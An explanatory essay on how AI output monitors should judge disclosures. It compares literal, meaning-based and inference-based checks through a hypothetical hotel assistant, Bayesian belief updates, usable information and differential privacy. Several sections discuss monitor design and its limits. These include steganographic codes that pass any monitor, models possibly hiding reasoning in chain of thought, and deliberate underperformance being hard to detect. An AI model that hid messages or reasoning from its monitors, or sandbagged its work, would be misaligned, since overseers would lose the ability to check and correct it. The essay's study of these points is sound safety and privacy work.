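# Should output monitors judge what a reader could infer, or only what the text says?

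## What does an output monitor judge, and what are the alternatives?

An output monitor is a program or model that reads what an AI system writes and decides whether to pass, flag or block it. Developers use monitors because training alone does not reliably stop a language model from producing text it should withhold, such as instructions for a weapon or a customer's medical details. A monitor is usually one of several safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes, for example, a system that combines a safety-trained model with input filters, output filters and content monitors. An earlier update in the same series (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists what operators can do when a monitor finds something: log it, filter or modify the content, flag the activity, or trigger a failsafe or a human override.

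Every output monitor needs a standard for separating acceptable text from unacceptable text. The simplest is a list of forbidden words. A monitor can also judge what the text means, or what a reader would learn from it, which may be more than the text states. The choice of standard affects what the monitor catches and how much harmless text it blocks.

### Where a monitor sits and what it reads

An output monitor can work while the model is still generating, in the interval between the finished text and its delivery, or after delivery. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, compared checks on the response with the common practice of classifying only the user's request, which settles the matter before any output exists. They had seven openly available models answer about 6,000 prompts. The datasets that supplied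 the prompts labelled 53% of them malicious, yet only 8.5% drew a harmful response from even one of the seven models. A system that refused on the prompt alone would turn away many people who would have received a safe answer. (Some of the malicious labels marked attempts to hijack a model's instructions, not requests for harmful content, and this accounts for part of the difference.)

Waiting for the whole response avoids those refusals, but the operator then pays to generate text that the monitor blocks. Mishra and colleagues' classifiers detected harm almost as well from the first third of a response as from all of it. This result probably depends on the kind of harm. When a model complies with a dangerous request, its opening words tend to show it, but a confidential fact can appear in the last clause of an otherwise acceptable reply, so a monitor for confidential facts has to read to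 the end. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that does this, judging tokens (the word fragments a model produces) in batches as they appear, with the conversation so far as context.

Once the text has been delivered, a monitor can no longer prevent a disclosure, but it can still help an investigation. When an AI agent works through many steps, monitoring can also lead to the agent being interrupted before it finishes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes internal monitoring that pages staff who can stop the work.

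Monitors also differ in what they read. All read the final answer, many also read the conversation, and some read the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) cautions that a chain of thought often correlates with the model's internal computation but may not reflect it perfectly.

OpenAI gave one monitor only the inputs and the chain of thought, another the inputs, actions and outputs, and a third everything. Monitors with access to the chain of thought did substantially better on average than the one without it. The advantage is largest for subtle misconduct, because deliberately poor work and an honest mistake can look the same from the outside. The advantage also depends on the model. GPT-6 Astra often wrote shorter chains of thought than its predecessor and left out evidence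 the monitor needed.

The chain of thought is of limited use for judging a disclosure, though. It is evidence of how the model arrived at its reply, and it may contain the confidential fact. But what the recipient can work out depends on what they have read, which is normally the conversation and the final answer.

### Three standards and a hotel

In a hypothetical case, a hotel uses an AI assistant to answer callers, and the assistant must not disclose who is staying there. A caller asks, "Is Ms Rao staying with you?" The assistant replies, "I can have a message brought up to her room."

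A **literal check** looks for listed words, strings or patterns in the text. The hotel's list might include guests' names, their room numbers, and phrases such as "is staying with us" and "has checked in". The reply contains none of these, so it passes. The hotel could add "her room" to the list, but the monitor would then also block harmless replies, such as an offer to send towels to "her room" when a mother requests them for her daughter next door.

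A **meaning check** judges what the text states or plainly implies when read alone. Read this way, the reply offers to carry a message to a woman's room, which is a routine hotel service. It implies that some woman has a room there but not which woman, so it passes this check too.

An **inference check** judges what a specified recipient would learn from the text, given what that recipient already knows. Here the recipient is the caller, who has just asked about Ms Rao, so "her" can only refer to Ms Rao. The hotel can bring a message up to her room only if she has a room there. The caller would therefore learn that Ms Rao is staying at the hotel, so the inference check blocks the reply.

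The assistant could have written, "I can't discuss guests, but I can take a message and deliver it if she is staying here." That is safe only if callers get the same answer about people who are not staying there. If the assistant instead says "We have nobody of that name" about those people, callers who get the careful answer can infer that she is a guest. An inference check therefore has to consider how the assistant would have replied if the facts had been different, which the reply itself doesn't show.

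*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) defines an output monitor as a function that takes a prompt *X* and an output *O* and returns probabilities for a label *Y*, such as "this code cheats its tests". A chain-of-thought monitor takes the reasoning text *Z* in place of *O*. In the paper's setup, the label is a property of the output, or of the output and the prompt together. Literal and meaning checks need only *O*. An inference check needs *O*, *X* and a description of the recipient, including what the recipient already knew. The paper's definition has no input for that description.

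### Why a recipient can learn more than the words state

The gap between wording and inference has three sources, and small changes to the hotel case separate them.

In the original call, the gap comes from **earlier turns**, because the caller's question supplies the name that the reply leaves out. Suppose that Ms Rao's husband, who checked in with her that morning, calls the desk from the hotel bar and asks how he can get word to her. The assistant gives the same reply, word for word, and he learns nothing about who is staying. No standard applied to the reply alone can block it in the first call and pass it in the second. The remedy is to show the monitor the conversation. Anthropic does this with an exchange classifier, which judges a model's output together with the input that prompted it.

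**Background knowledge** can also let a caller infer that Ms Rao is a guest, even if the conversation has not mentioned her. A caller asks when the pool opens, and the assistant replies that it opens late this week because the national butterfly champion trains there before breakfast. A caller who follows swimming knows that Ms Rao holds the title, and may also know that only guests can use the pool. A full transcript would not help the monitor, because these facts are not in it.

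Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) study this kind of case in *InferPriv*, which looks at AI assistants that write messages on a user's behalf. In one example, an assistant books a hotel for a user with diabetes and asks for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. The message never mentions diabetes, but the travel coordinator who reads it may well infer it. They call this inferential leakage, as opposed to direct leakage, where the message names the condition. Nobody in the example is trying to hide or extract anything, and the disclosure comes from details the assistant volunteers to be considerate.

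The remaining source is **a code agreed in advance**. Suppose the caller and someone who controls the assistant's wording have agreed that a certain polite closing phrase means "she is here". The caller asks about parking, and the assistant gives accurate information and ends with that phrase. A monitor with the whole transcript and broad general knowledge would find nothing wrong.

Steganography is hiding a message in ordinary-looking text so that only a reader with the code can recover it. Ordinary encryption instead produces visible gibberish, which reveals that there is a secret. In AI safety, there is also a worry that a model could hide reasoning in an innocent-looking chain of thought, though OpenAI reports that its evaluations found no such ability in GPT-6 Astra.

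Codes are the hardest of these cases because more context does not solve them. Anwar and colleagues split the error of a chain-of-thought monitor into two parts. The *information gap* measures how badly the monitor misreads what the reasoning implies about the model's output. The *elicitation error* measures how badly it would judge that output even if it knew the output. They expect elicitation error to be the larger part in current models, and the information gap to become the larger part if models begin to reason in code. In the hotel example, a monitor that reads the caller's question but fails to connect "her" with Ms Rao has made a mistake that a better monitor would avoid. If the monitor lacks the code, though, its reasoning is not at fault, and the steganographic gap remains however well it reasons. This gap is the difference between what the caller gains and what a comparable reader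 without the code gains.

### What each side argues

The case for inference checks starts from the purpose of the rule, which is to protect guests like Ms Rao from anyone who wants to find them. A caller who hears the assistant mention "her room" can go to the hotel and look for her, just as if the assistant had answered yes. Huang and colleagues count any inference of a sensitive attribute as a privacy violation unless the task required the information. They include inferences from both stated and implied content, because the recipient cannot unlearn either.

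Mireshghallah, in *From Black and White to Gray*, reaches a similar position through contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy as the appropriate flow of information. A flow has a sender, a recipient, a subject, a type of information and a principle under which it passes. Changing the recipient alone can turn a proper flow into a violation. For example, an employee's salary can go to the human resources department but should not go unprompted to a coworker. A list of forbidden phrases doesn't take the recipient into account. Mireshghallah objects to companies writing one set of fixed rules and training a model to apply it to everybody.

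The opposing view is that an operator can hold a monitor only to what the text says. The hotel can write down a list, test it and show it to an auditor, and two people who apply it to the same reply will reach the same verdict. An inference check depends on estimating what the reader knows and how hard they will think. If the estimate assumes a clever and well-informed reader, much ordinary text looks like a disclosure.

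A mathematical argument also supports this side. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) treat a policy as a set of forbidden texts and call a monitor exact if it blocks those texts and no others. They prove that when a model can produce any finite text, an exact monitor exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can correctly determine whether any given text is forbidden. A list of banned phrases is decidable, and a simple program can enforce it in a single pass through the text.

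They then define a policy that forbids every message after which the recipient performs a harmful action. If the recipient carries out whatever program a message encodes, with unlimited time and memory, an algorithm that decided which messages the policy forbids would also solve the halting problem, the problem of determining whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do that. Every monitor for such a policy therefore misjudges infinitely many texts, and a monitor that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

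The hotel's caller is not a perfect interpreter of programs, and Amer and colleagues state that their result is not a theorem about persuasion. The result also sets no minimum on the average error rate, and for outputs of limited length an exact monitor always exists in principle, though it may be hard to find. Amer and colleagues recommend writing any requirement defined by meaning or effect as a tolerated error rate, for a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary. For example, nobody can certify by inspecting replies that a caller will never learn who is staying, but the hotel can test whether more than one in a thousand ordinary callers learn it. The argument is therefore a reason not to promise perfection from inference checks, but it leaves open whether they do better than the alternatives.

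### Points on a scale

The three standards differ in how much a monitor takes into account beyond the words themselves, and many checks fall between them. A literal check can use a little context, such as blocking a word unless a certain other word follows it. A meaning check is already closer to an inference check if the model running it can identify the butterfly champion. A check that uses the caller's question but assumes nothing about what else the caller knows would catch the reply about Ms Rao's room but might miss the one about the pool.

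Operators can also combine standards. The hotel might run a literal check on every reply for names and room numbers, which takes almost no compute, and keep the slower inference check for the calls that need it. Cunningham and colleagues save compute in a similar way, by screening all traffic with a lightweight classifier and sending only about a tenth of it to a more demanding one. But if the hotel sends a reply to the inference check only when it contains a listed phrase, "I can have a message brought up to her room" will never reach that check. The first stage would have to screen the caller's question instead, and pass on any call in which the caller has named a person.

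## How can "what a reader could infer" be measured?

A reader infers something from a text when reading it changes what they believe. Measuring an inference therefore requires measuring the reader's belief before and after reading.

### Belief before and after a reply

The caller who asks about Ms Rao hears, "I can have a message brought up to her room." Suppose that before the call, the caller puts the chance that she is staying (the prior) at 0.20. Suppose also that the assistant gives this reply with probability 0.60 if she is staying. If she is not, the probability is 0.05, because the assistant occasionally answers without checking the register.

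The caller could have come to hear the reply in two ways. Either Ms Rao is staying and the assistant gave it, which has probability 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12, or she is not staying and the assistant gave it anyway, which has probability 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, divides the first figure by the sum of the two:

P(staying | reply) = 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.04) = 0.75

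The result is the posterior, the caller's belief after the reply. The gain in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the posterior to the prior, log₂(0.75 / 0.20), or about 1.9. Each bit doubles the probability the caller gives to the truth, so this reply nearly doubled it twice.

The gain depends partly on what the caller already believed. Ms Rao's husband starts at 1.00 and stays there. A caller who thought it very unlikely that she was in town, and started at 0.01, ends at about 0.11. That is a gain of 3.4 bits, more than the first caller's, yet this caller still thinks she is probably somewhere else. An operator has to decide whether its rule limits the gain or the final probability. If the hotel's rule is that no caller should end up more than 50% sure, the reply breaks it for the first caller but not for the sceptical one. If the rule instead caps the gain at two bits, the reply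 breaks it only for the sceptical caller.

### What the assistant would have written otherwise

Now suppose that the assistant gives the same reply with probability 0.60 whether or not Ms Rao is staying. The calculation becomes 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.48) = 0.20, which was the caller's initial estimate, so the caller has learned nothing about her even though the words are the same.

An inference check therefore has to consider what the assistant would have written if the facts had been different. Two hotels' assistants could produce identical transcripts even though only one disclosed that someone was a guest. The difference is the probability that the assistant would have given the same reply if that person had no booking, which is 0.05 at one hotel and 0.60 at the other. A monitor needs a way to estimate that probability. One way is to delete Ms Rao's booking, run the assistant on the same question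 many times, and count how often it gives the same reply.

Public authorities in the United Kingdom face the same problem. The Freedom of Information Act normally requires them to say whether they hold requested information, but they may refuse to confirm or deny it when the answer would itself reveal something. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the Act, explains the reasoning in *When to Refuse to Confirm or Deny Holding Information* (2024). An authority may respond this way even when it holds nothing, because otherwise, as a tribunal explained in 2012, the response would amount to admitting that it holds the information. Another tribunal had noted in 2010 that if an authority denies holding information to one requester, a later requester who gets no denial will infer that it holds what they asked for. The ICO's *Can we use this exemption to neither confirm nor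 deny?* adds that people will notice over time if an authority refuses only when it holds the information.

An assistant that gives the same answer only some of the time still provides some protection. Suppose the hotel's assistant always says "I can't discuss guests" when the person is staying there, but says it only half the time when the person is not, and otherwise says it has no guest by that name. For a caller who hears "I can't discuss guests", the probability that the person is staying there rises from 0.20 to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.40), or 0.33. This assumes the caller knows how often the assistant gives each answer. Someone who calls once may misjudge this and draw the wrong conclusion, but someone who has tested the assistant with a dozen invented names will have a good estimate.

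### How a reader fills in the alternatives

Most callers have never tested the assistant, and they still understand "her room" at once. They do it by assuming that people choose their words for a reason. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, turned this assumption into a formula, which others have since developed into the Rational Speech Acts model. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, describe it as three layers of reasoning, each built on the one below:

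- A *literal listener* takes a word at its dictionary meaning, rules out everything of which the word is false, and otherwise keeps their prior: L₀(s | u) ∝ P(s) × [u is true of s]. Here *u* is the utterance, *s* is a possible state of the world, and ∝ means "in proportion to".
- A *speaker* prefers words that would lead the literal listener to the right answer, less any cost of saying them: S₁(u | s) ∝ exp(α × (log L₀(s | u) − cost(u))). The number α sets how strictly the speaker picks the best word.
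- A *pragmatic listener* applies Bayes' rule to that speaker: L₁(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S₁(u | s).

Their worked example has three objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker has one of them in mind and may say one word, "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". All four words take the same effort to say, α is 1, and the listener starts out considering each object equally likely. The speaker says "blue".

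| | Blue square | Blue circle | Green square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal listener's belief | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Chance that a speaker who means this object says "blue" | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Pragmatic listener's belief | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |

The middle row takes into account the other words the speaker could have used. A speaker who means the blue circle could say "circle", which fits only that object, and so says "circle" twice as often as "blue". A speaker who means the blue square has no such word, since "blue" and "square" each fit two objects. The pragmatic listener divides 0.50 by the row's total of 0.83 and gets a probability of 0.60 for the blue square. "Blue" is equally true of both blue objects, so the listener favours the square only because the speaker did not say "circle".

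Frank and Goodman tested the model by asking people to bet on which object a speaker meant. They measured the prior separately, by asking another group to bet after telling them that the speaker had used a word they, the listeners, did not know. The prior alone did not predict the first group's bets (a correlation of 0.19), but when the model combined it with the speaker's likely choices, its predictions correlated with the bets at 0.99. That correlation fell to 0.87 when they excluded the cases where the model predicted a bet of 0 or 100, which are easy to get right.

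The literal listener corresponds roughly to a meaning check, and the pragmatic listener to an inference check. Scontras and colleagues define the difference between the two readings as the listener's belief under the pragmatic reading minus the same listener's belief under the literal one. For the blue square, this difference is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10, which a meaning check would miss.

The difference can be positive even when the listener ends up believing something else. Suppose the listener's prior is 0.60 for the blue circle and 0.20 for each of the squares. Hearing "blue" gives the blue square a probability of 0.25 if the listener takes the word literally and 0.33 if they interpret it pragmatically, but the circle is still more likely in both cases. A monitor that looked only at the reader's best guess would therefore detect no change.

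The model fits the hotel example less well because it assumes a speaker who wants the listener to find the truth, and the hotel has instructed its assistant to withhold it. A caller who assumes ordinary helpfulness may take the lack of a plain "yes" to mean "no", but one who knows the hotel's policy will not, because the assistant would avoid "yes" either way. Scontras and colleagues describe later versions of the model in which the listener also reasons about what the speaker knows and what else the speaker might want. The number of alternatives is also a practical obstacle. The speaker in the model's example has four words to choose from, but an assistant can compose any sentence, so a monitor can only sample what the assistant might have written.

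### From one reply to an average

Bayes' rule gives the gain from one reply to one caller. An operator that wants to compare two versions of an assistant needs an average over everything each version might say. The classical measure is Shannon mutual information, which Claude Shannon's information theory defines as the fall in uncertainty about one thing, *Y*, from observing another, *X*:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

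*H* is entropy, the average number of bits of surprise on learning the truth. With a prior of 0.20, the caller starts with 0.72 bits of uncertainty about Ms Rao. In 16% of calls, the caller hears the reply about her room and has 0.81 bits left. In the other 84%, the caller hears something else, lowers the probability to about 0.10, and has 0.45 bits left. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.51 bits, so the mutual information is 0.72 − 0.51 = 0.21 bits.

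That average is far below the 1.9 bits from the reply itself because most of the calls it covers are about people who are not guests, and those calls reveal little. Quoting the average alone is therefore misleading when the rule is meant to protect guests. Entropy is also a poor way to judge a single reply. Hearing about "her room" raises the caller's uncertainty from 0.72 to 0.81 bits, because a probability of 0.75 is closer to an even chance than 0.20 is, even though the caller is now much closer to the truth.

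A more basic defect of mutual information for this purpose is that it ignores who is reading. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. If the encryption key is public, such a reader could work out the plain text from the encrypted text and vice versa, so the two carry exactly the same Shannon information about anything one might want to predict. But an ordinary reader learns a good deal from the plain text and almost nothing from the encrypted text. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about any complicated encoding, where the total information can be high while the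 part a given reader can use is low.

Xu and colleagues' remedy is to fix the reader first. They describe a reader as a set *V* of prediction methods that the reader is able to carry out. Each method *f* takes a text *x*, or no text at all (written ∅), and returns probabilities for *Y*. The reader's uncertainty is the average surprise under the best method in the set, and usable information is the amount by which the text reduces it:

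Hᵥ(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log f[x](y) that any f in V achieves

Hᵥ(Y | ∅) = the lowest average of −log f[∅](y) that any f in V achieves

Iᵥ(X → Y) = Hᵥ(Y | ∅) − Hᵥ(Y | X)

Usable information equals Shannon mutual information when *V* contains every possible method. If *V* contains only what an English-speaking caller can do unaided, and the assistant answers in French, the mutual information is still 0.21 bits but the usable information falls to about zero. It rises again when the caller opens a translation app, since the app adds methods to *V*. This violates the data processing inequality, under which processing a message cannot increase the information in it. Xu and colleagues regard the violation as an advantage, because decryption makes a message more useful to its reader.

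Their definition requires that a reader can always ignore the text, so usable information is never negative on average, but it can be negative for a single text. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) sets out the measure for single texts, pointwise *V*-information, which is negative when the reader would have predicted better without the text. In the hotel example, this happens when the assistant offers to bring a message to "her room" although Ms Rao is not staying there. The probability the caller gives to the truth drops from 0.80 to 0.25, a loss of about 1.7 bits.

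Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, which is notoriously hard to estimate for data as complex as text. Xu and colleagues prove that if *V* is not too complicated, the error in an estimate from a sample typically shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The hotel could collect replies for which it knows whether the person was staying, fit one predictor that uses the replies and one that does not, and compare their average surprise. If *V* is very flexible and there are few replies, the first predictor may fit accidents of the sample, which would make the estimate wrong.

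### Scoring decisions, and subtracting the baseline

Measuring surprise requires a reader who states a full set of probabilities. People rarely do, and language models do it unreliably. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, note that comparisons between models based on their probabilities are brittle and sensitive to differences of style. They replace surprise with a utility function *u*, which scores the reader's answer or action against the truth. *X* now stands for what the reader has anyway, and *Z* for the text in question:

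Uᵥ(Y | X) = the highest average score that any reader in V achieves with X alone

Uᵥ(Y | X, Z) = the highest average score that any reader in V achieves with X and Z

Iᵥ(Z → Y | X) = Uᵥ(Y | X, Z) − Uᵥ(Y | X)

This is close to the definition of an inference check, where *V* stands for the recipient's abilities and *X* for what the recipient already has. Anwar and colleagues use it to define the steganographic gap.

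Suppose the score is whether the caller guesses correctly. Before the call, the caller's best guess is that Ms Rao is not staying, which is right 80% of the time. After the call, the caller does best by guessing "staying" if they hear about her room and "not staying" otherwise, which is right 88% of the time (0.12 + 0.76). The assistant's answers have raised the caller's accuracy by 8 percentage points.

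Without subtracting the baseline, the hotel would get 88% and might conclude that its assistant gives nearly everyone away, even though an assistant that answered every question with "Good afternoon" would score 80%. The baseline matters as much when comparing readers. Anwar and colleagues gave a small model and a larger one the same kind of reasoning text. When most of the text was legible, the small model, which had started from a lower score, gained more. Ranking the two models by their final scores would have hidden this.

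Neglecting the baseline has misled researchers before. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) re-examined attacks that try to recover a missing fact about a person, such as their race, by querying a model trained on that person's record. In three of four tests, three of the attacks did worse than always guessing the most common value. Much of the apparent leakage was imputation, a standard statistical method for filling in a missing value from the others.

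The right baseline depends on what the reader already knew, as another of their experiments shows. They used each method to pick the 100 people in a Texas data set most likely to be Hispanic. An attacker who already had 5,000 similar records was right on 62% of the picks without the model and 64% with full access to its internals. An attacker with only 50 records was right on 24% without the model and 50% with it. The same model added 2 points for the first attacker and 26 for the second. Jayaraman and Evans note that many researchers do not count it as a privacy risk when a model reveals a pattern in a population. They agree with Graham Cormode, who argues that it is a risk if the pattern lets somebody infer more about an individual, even if that person's record was not in the data.

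A poorly chosen score can also hide a disclosure. The sceptical caller who started at 0.01 would guess "not staying" both before and after the reply, so the gain in correct guesses is zero, even though the probability has risen elevenfold. If the hotel fears that someone will come to look for Ms Rao, it should score how the reply affects the decision to come. A caller who would make the trip for a one-in-ten chance of finding her has gained a great deal from the reply.

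### Right for the wrong reason

A reader can be right about a protected fact without learning it from the text. Suppose a conference has booked all its speakers into a hotel, and a caller who knows that Ms Rao is speaking puts the probability that she is staying there at 0.95. The hotel's assistant replies, "I can't discuss guests," as it does to everyone, so the caller's probability stays at 0.95. The caller's belief is correct, but it is a guess from a base rate, and any measure that subtracts the initial probability from the final one gives the reply a score of zero.

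Guesses from a stereotype are harder to classify, because the text plays a part. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Are Advanced Anonymizers*, report cases in which a person had written about the shade of lipstick they liked to wear. The anonymiser removed every mention of the writer's sex, and a model still guessed correctly that she was a woman. They leave open whether such a text counts as anonymised. Their main score is the share of correct guesses, so it treats the attribute as exposed. They therefore also had the guessing model rate whether it had relied on direct evidence in the text or purely on statistical bias. This separates the two cases if the model's ratings accurately reflect what it relied on.

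A mention of wearing lipstick is usable information about the writer's gender if, in the population in question, the people who write about wearing it are mostly women. A reader who uses that fact will then guess better on average than one who ignores it. But a reader's stereotypes may not be accurate for that population.

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, show that a model's inferences can be much more accurate for some users than for others. They collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, removed messages in which users stated who they were, and had a language model infer each person's age bracket, gender and country. The model did well above the baseline of always guessing the most common answer. Its explanations assumed that technical topics indicate a man, technical skill a Westerner,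 fluent English an American, and contemporary interests a young person. It misclassified half of the women as men, misread about half of the Pakistani users, and placed nobody aged 45 or over in the right bracket. An average gain in bits adds the gains for people who fit these assumptions and subtracts the losses for people who were misdescribed because they didn't, so it can look modest while many individuals are fully exposed.

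Some tests exclude stereotypes by design. *GraphProfiler* (2026) instructs its model not to guess from stereotypes and to answer "Unknown" when the texts do not support an inference, although it allows indirect clues that are concrete and belong to the user. *DAIQ* (2025) gives models questions written to contain no demographic clues and counts any guess about the person asking as an error, even if it is correct. It therefore tests whether models refrain from guessing and does not measure how much a text reveals.

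Huang and colleagues test whether sensitive facts in an assistant's memory change its replies in ways that let a reader infer those facts. The assistant answers the same request five times with the facts in its memory and five times without them, as a control. A separate model reads each reply and names up to three attributes the user may have. A case gains 1 point if any reply written with the facts leads to the right attribute, and loses 1 point if any control reply does. If a stereotype produces the same correct guess from both sets, the case therefore scores 0. If the guess was prompted by a change that the sensitive fact made to the reply, the case counts as leakage, even if the reader relied on a crude generalisation.

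| Measure | Correct guess from a base rate alone | Correct guess from a stereotype about the text |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct guesses (Staab and colleagues' main score) | Disclosure | Disclosure |
| Usable information (Xu and colleagues; Anwar and colleagues) | No disclosure | Disclosure, if the stereotype improves guesses on average |
| Gain over control replies (Huang and colleagues) | No disclosure | Disclosure, if the sensitive fact changed the reply |
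| Concrete evidence required (*GraphProfiler*) | No disclosure | No disclosure |

For an output monitor, the comparison with control replies is the most useful of these. Suppose a user asks an assistant to post a question about lipstick. The assistant would write about lipstick whether or not its memory included the user's sex, so blocking the post would only stop the user from asking. But if the assistant brings up lipstick unprompted in a message about parking, because its memory records that the user is a woman, the monitor has a reason to remove the mention. A monitor that required concrete evidence would pass both messages, and one that counted correct guesses would block both. The comparison also takes the most computation of the four, since the monitor would have to generate several extra replies for each live reply it judged.

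## Which reader should the monitor assume?

An inference check cannot produce a verdict until the operator specifies an **assumed reader**, including how much that reader knows, how skilled they are, and how much effort they will make. The verdict on the hotel assistant's reply about the butterfly champion training in the pool depends heavily on which reader the operator chooses.

| Assumed reader | What this reader brings to the text | Does the reply disclose that Ms Rao is a guest? |
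|---|---|---|
| An ordinary reader | General knowledge and a few seconds' attention | No, because few people can name the champion |
| The actual recipient | Whatever this particular caller knows | Only if this caller follows swimming |
| A motivated searcher | A search engine and the patience to make enquiries | Yes, within minutes |
| The strongest reader conceivable | Any outside fact and unlimited reasoning | Yes, and so could almost any other useful reply |

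### The strongest reader conceivable

A cautious operator might assume the strongest reader, since a text from which this reader can infer nothing private is safe with everyone. The statistician Tore Dalenius similarly proposed in 1977 that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn anything about an individual that they could not learn without it. *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) proves that a useful database cannot meet this goal in general.

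They illustrate the problem with the height of Terry Gross, an American radio host. Suppose a reader has heard that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman, and thinks that this average could be any whole number of inches from 62 to 69. For this reader, Gross has eight equally likely heights, from 60 to 67 inches. A database then gives the average as 66 inches (the figures are invented). The reader subtracts two and learns that Gross is 64 inches tall, a gain of 3 bits. A reader with only the average or only the comparison would learn almost nothing about her height. The inference works even if Gross is not in the database.

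The proof extends this to any output from which readers learn something they could not have guessed. For every such output, some possible tip links a secret to the new information. The tip is useless alone, but a reader who also has the output can almost always recover the secret. Adding noise does not prevent this if the output remains useful. An output from which nobody learns anything, such as a blank page, is safe.

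The same thing can happen at the hotel if a friend has told the caller that Ms Rao is staying at the one hotel in town whose restaurant closes at 9.40. There are 32 hotels, so the caller gives each a probability of 1/32. The caller asks about dinner, the assistant replies that the kitchen closes at 9.40, and the probability for this hotel rises to 1. The caller gains 5 bits, compared with 1.9 bits from the reply about "her room". A monitor that assumed the strongest reader would therefore have to block the restaurant's opening hours.

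Dwork and Naor call the adversary in their proof "arguably contrived". They conclude that any discussion of disclosure has to deal with what the reader already knows, not that limiting disclosure is pointless.

### Limiting only the added risk

They also recommend a different goal, which is to limit how much a person's own data can change the output. The formal version is differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and Frank McSherry defined in 2006. Let *D₁* and *D₂* be two data sets that are identical except that one of them has an extra person's record. A randomised procedure *K* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible outputs,

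Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S]

The operator chooses ε. With ε at 0.1, adding or removing one person's record can make an output at most about 1.1 times as likely.

The reply that the hotel's restaurant closes at 9.40 is equally likely whether or not Ms Rao has a booking, so its ratio is 1 and it passes. The caller with the tip still finds her, but her booking did not cause the disclosure, and deleting her record would not have prevented it. The reply about "her room" is 12 times as likely if she is staying as if she is not (0.60 against 0.05), so it fails unless ε is at least about 2.5. Control replies, generated without her booking, give a rough estimate of this ratio.

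The definition does not mention a reader, but it protects people even from one who knows every record except theirs, which is very strict for a hotel. Suppose the assistant tells a caller that three rooms are left tonight, and there would be four without Ms Rao's booking. A caller who knew about all the other bookings could work out that there was one more, and if they also knew that Ms Rao was the only other person who might have booked, they would know it was hers. The assistant would never have said "three" without her booking, so no value of ε permits the reply.

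A statistical database can solve this by adding random noise to its counts, but a hotel that did so would sell rooms it didn't have. To give callers the true number, the hotel has to argue that no real caller knows about all the other bookings, which is an assumption about the reader.

### How three legal systems fix the reader

Privacy regulators have long had to make such assumptions. Their rules mostly concern whether someone can tell whom a record is about, whereas the hotel's problem is whether someone can learn a fact about a person they can already name. In both cases, though, whoever writes the rule has to decide what to assume about how much the reader knows and how hard they will try to find out more.

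The US federal health privacy rule gives hospitals two ways to treat a record as de-identified (*Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, in the eCFR, the online version of the federal regulations). One is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, telephone numbers, email addresses and all dates more precise than a year. The hospital may keep the first three digits of a postcode if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. This is close to a literal check, since a program can find most of the items, but the last item is any other unique identifying characteristic, which takes judgement to recognise. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient, so deleting the name is not enough if it knows that the record describes the only astronaut in town.

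The alternative is an inference check. An expert in statistical methods must determine that the risk is "very small" that an anticipated recipient could identify the patient from the record, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert must also document the analysis. There is no set standard for "very small", so the expert decides what it means in each case (Network for Public Health Law, 2020). Some experts put a time limit on their certificates because the risk changes.

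The rule also lets a hospital restrict what the reader does. For research, public health or health care operations, the hospital may release a "limited data set" that keeps full dates, towns and postcodes, if the recipient signs an agreement not to identify or contact the patients. The data are still protected health information, and the recipient may be able to work out whom they describe, so the protection comes from the agreement.

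**United Kingdom.** The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, assumes a reader who is trying to identify people in anonymised data. Its guidance, *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, requires organisations to apply a "motivated intruder" test, which Britain's information rights tribunal also uses. The intruder is reasonably competent, can use the internet, libraries and public documents, and will question people who may know more. The guidance gives investigative journalists, stalkers and estranged partners as examples, and lists AI chatbots among the intruder's likely sources. For valuable data, such as financial records, organisations should also consider intruders who have specialist skills or are willing to break the law.

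The test assumes a reader well short of the strongest conceivable. Organisations don't have to consider purely hypothetical risks, and a lucky guess does not count as a disclosure. The ICO also separates recorded facts from personal knowledge. For example, the electoral register may list Mr Stevens's address, but only somebody who has spoken to his wife knows that he is in hospital. The ICO recommends considering recorded facts first, because an organisation can check them more easily than what people know.

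The answer can change while the text stays the same. In one of the guidance's examples, a researcher requests the same statistics about a public programme every year. The authority releases them three times and then refuses, because the programme has shrunk, a high-profile event has given people a reason to look for its members, and press reports have made more information available. (The guidance has itself been under review since a new data law came into force in June 2025.)

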